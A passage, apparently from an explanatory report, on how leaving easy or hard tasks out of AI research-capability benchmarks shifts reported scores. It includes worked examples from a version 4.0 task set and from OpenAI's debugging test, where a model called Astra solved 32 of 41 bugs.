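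Version 4.0 also removed two tasks because every current model solved them in all five attempts. Such tasks no longer help rank models, but removing them makes the set harder. If the evaluator in the example removed ten tasks that every model solves, the first agent's score would fall from 36 of 80 (45%) to 26 of 70 (37%). A company that wants to know what share of its research work a model can do should therefore keep the easy tasks, or at least publish a score that includes them.

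OpenAI's account of its debugging test includes some of the facts in the table: the number of bugs, the time researchers needed and whether the score is below the company's indicative threshold. It does not give the number of bugs OpenAI considered but left out, or list the tools its researchers had and the model lacked. Astra solved 32 of the 41 bugs, or 78%. If OpenAI had left out ten other bugs because it could not restore them, Astra's score on all 51 would be between 63%, if it solved none of the ten, and 82%, if it solved all of them. When a score is high, leaving out hard items can raise it much more than leaving out easy ones can lower it.
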